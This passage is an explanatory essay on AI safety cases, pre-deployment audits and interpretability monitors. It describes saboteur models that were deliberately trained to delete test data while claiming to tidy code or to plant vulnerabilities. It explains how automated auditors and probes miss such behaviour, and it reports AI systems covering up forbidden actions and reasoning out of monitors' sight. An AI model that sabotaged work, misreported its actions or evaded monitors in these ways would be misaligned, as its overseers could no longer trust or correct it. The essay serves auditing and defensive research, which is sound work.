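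Grosse acknowledged much of this in the sketch, warning that features of high concern may be hard to identify reliably, that features may not separate harmful contexts from harmless ones, and that artificially misaligned models may not resemble genuinely misaligned ones. The sketch also assumes that a model can't control the monitored activity if training never used that activity as a signal. According to Anthropic's post, a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

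### From the sketch to a real safety case

The first real safety argument of this kind was based on scenarios rather than circuits. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its current models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report covering nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The argument has a gap similar to that of a circuit-based argument, because a list of representative pathways may leave some out.

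Bowman adds that the plan developers had expected to follow proved inadequate for today's models. They had planned to show that a model isn't capable of serious harm, that it is aligned, or that other safeguards would contain it. But models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so developers could no longer argue that the models were incapable of serious harm.

The report cited audits as evidence that its models were unlikely to commit sabotage. In these audits, investigators examine a model for bad behaviour before its release. An audit used to show that bad behaviour is absent is only as good as its ability to detect it. Researchers can test this ability by planting a problem in a model and checking whether the auditors find it.

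### Audits of models with planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then used it to study how well audits work. In July 2025, they reported that automated auditing agents had also uncovered hidden goals in tests.

Anthropic's researchers have since developed other methods. *Activation Oracles* (December 2025) trains language models to answer questions about internal activity in ordinary language, and tests whether they can reveal misalignment introduced by further training. *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) trains a model to report behaviours it learned during further training, and the method also worked on models trained in very different ways. *AuditBench* (March 2026) collects 56 models with planted behaviours so that researchers can compare methods on the same cases.

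Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe one such test in detail in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Their audit examined what the models did and wrote, not their internal activity, but it raises the same questions about what a clean result means. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They used this version as one harmless model and trained a second on documents based on Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

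They also trained three saboteur models. They instructed the starting model to sabotage work done for Anthropic, collected its responses, deleted the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained the new models on what remained. One saboteur learned from egregious examples, such as deleting test data while claiming to tidy up code. The other two learned from responses to a prompt that asked for subtle sabotage, and one of these was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it commit serious safety violations. None of the three learned to hide its behaviour from auditors.

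An automated agent then tested each of the five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, estimating the chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model.

The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. The harmless models also behaved erratically at times, so the two subtle saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out. The human auditor succeeded because he read the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Many of the most incriminating ones scored highly for bizarre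 behaviour, a category that doesn't mention sabotage. An overall score can therefore look normal even when many individual transcripts have been flagged.

Treutlein and colleagues also describe a behaviour that the auditor missed during the game. When they gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed," and let it continue, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities. The researchers knew the auditor had missed this because they had put the behaviour in the model. For an ordinary model, they would have no list of hidden behaviours to compare with the auditor's findings.

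The test was also easier because all three saboteurs misbehaved, sometimes blatantly, in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. However, even the harmless models behaved worse than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released, which made the saboteurs harder to detect. The automated agent would have detected all three by itself if they had been compared with that version.

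Catching three saboteurs out of three is weak evidence about how often an audit misses one. Even if the three were a random sample of overt saboteurs, the 95% confidence upper limit on the miss rate would be 63%. If an auditor found the planted behaviour in all 56 models in AuditBench, the limit would be about 5%, again assuming a random sample. Neither limit would apply to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

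Deception is especially difficult in this respect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack examples that they can be reasonably confident are genuine strategic deception. Without them, it's hard to see how anyone could test whether a detector that works on artificial cases would work on real ones. The audits still provide a one-way test. If a method can't find a blatant behaviour that researchers planted, nobody should rely on it to find a subtle one that arose by itself.

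### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Some people have hoped that interpretability could give more certainty than any test of behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the goal as something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model. They reason that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want to hear, but that its internal processes would be much harder to fake.

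Neel Nanda, who co-authored the studies of patching and self-repair described earlier, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He agrees that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but thinks interpretability has equally serious flaws that the argument leaves out. Current tools reconstruct a model's activity with errors, and networks appear to represent many more features than they have neurons, so features overlap and are hard to separate.

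Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for a particular deceptive circuit, but can't prove that a model has none unless they know they haven't missed one. He asks how much of the model they would need to understand, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. He also thinks it's implausible in general that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

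The strength of this conclusion depends on how reliable a safeguard needs to be. Nanda, writing about superintelligent systems, loosely defines high reliability as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers can train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise a property from a model's activity. A commenter on Nanda's essay cited probes for strategic deception that seemed to be 95% to 99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of input in new generations of models, though they might do so in a well-studied area of a well-studied model. His reply fits the A to E model, where the alarm on A catches every case of H until inputs start to activate D.

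Another reader proposed a way around the problem of missed circuits. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could deploy only that part, instead of just running it alone as a test. This would leave out the rest of the model, including any deceptive circuit it contained. Researchers would then not need to show that all dangerous pathways pass through the known circuit, because no other pathway would be running.

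The proposal would work only if the understood part could do useful work by itself, and current circuits are far from that. According to one reply, the best explanations account for about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they describe. Nanda also worried that researchers might not understand what they kept. The exact strengths of a reconstruction's features can carry information that the features' labels don't describe, and many parts that each make sense alone might combine in unexpected ways.

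### One layer among several

Nanda still wants to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect defences. Others he suggests include having another model read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), asking many copies of a model the same questions to look for inconsistencies, and building scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Interpretability could work in some cases where these methods fail. He also argues that a method that would fail against a superintelligent system can still be worth having for powerful but less capable ones.

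A second monitor helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the first one misses. Suppose one monitor reads a model's text, another reads its internal activity, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Researchers who planned to combine the two would need to test them on the same dangerous actions and count those that both missed. This joint miss rate could also change with new inputs.

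In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a big convert to probes, which he described as simple and boring but effective. Using a probe doesn't require understanding a circuit, so as probes become more common, monitoring is becoming separate from explaining mechanisms. Researchers judge a probe by how well it predicts, so they can measure how often it misses known cases but not unknown ones.

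His team at Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described this shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

### Monitoring in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly been trying to understand neural networks fully, a long-term effort that involved breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already behaved badly in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover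 up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

The other layers of defence may also be getting weaker. Nanda expected early systems to be easier to monitor by reading their chain of thought than by using interpretability, but some readers of his essay doubted that this would remain possible. Lindsey now reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors of internal activity are therefore more valuable, because they might catch what the text no longer shows, but they are still as incomplete as before.

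Lindsey describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as increasingly practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a tool doesn't need a list of dangerous features prepared in advance, so it could reveal a pathway that nobody had thought to watch. It could also omit that pathway, and the developer would then see the same reassuring text as when nothing was wrong.
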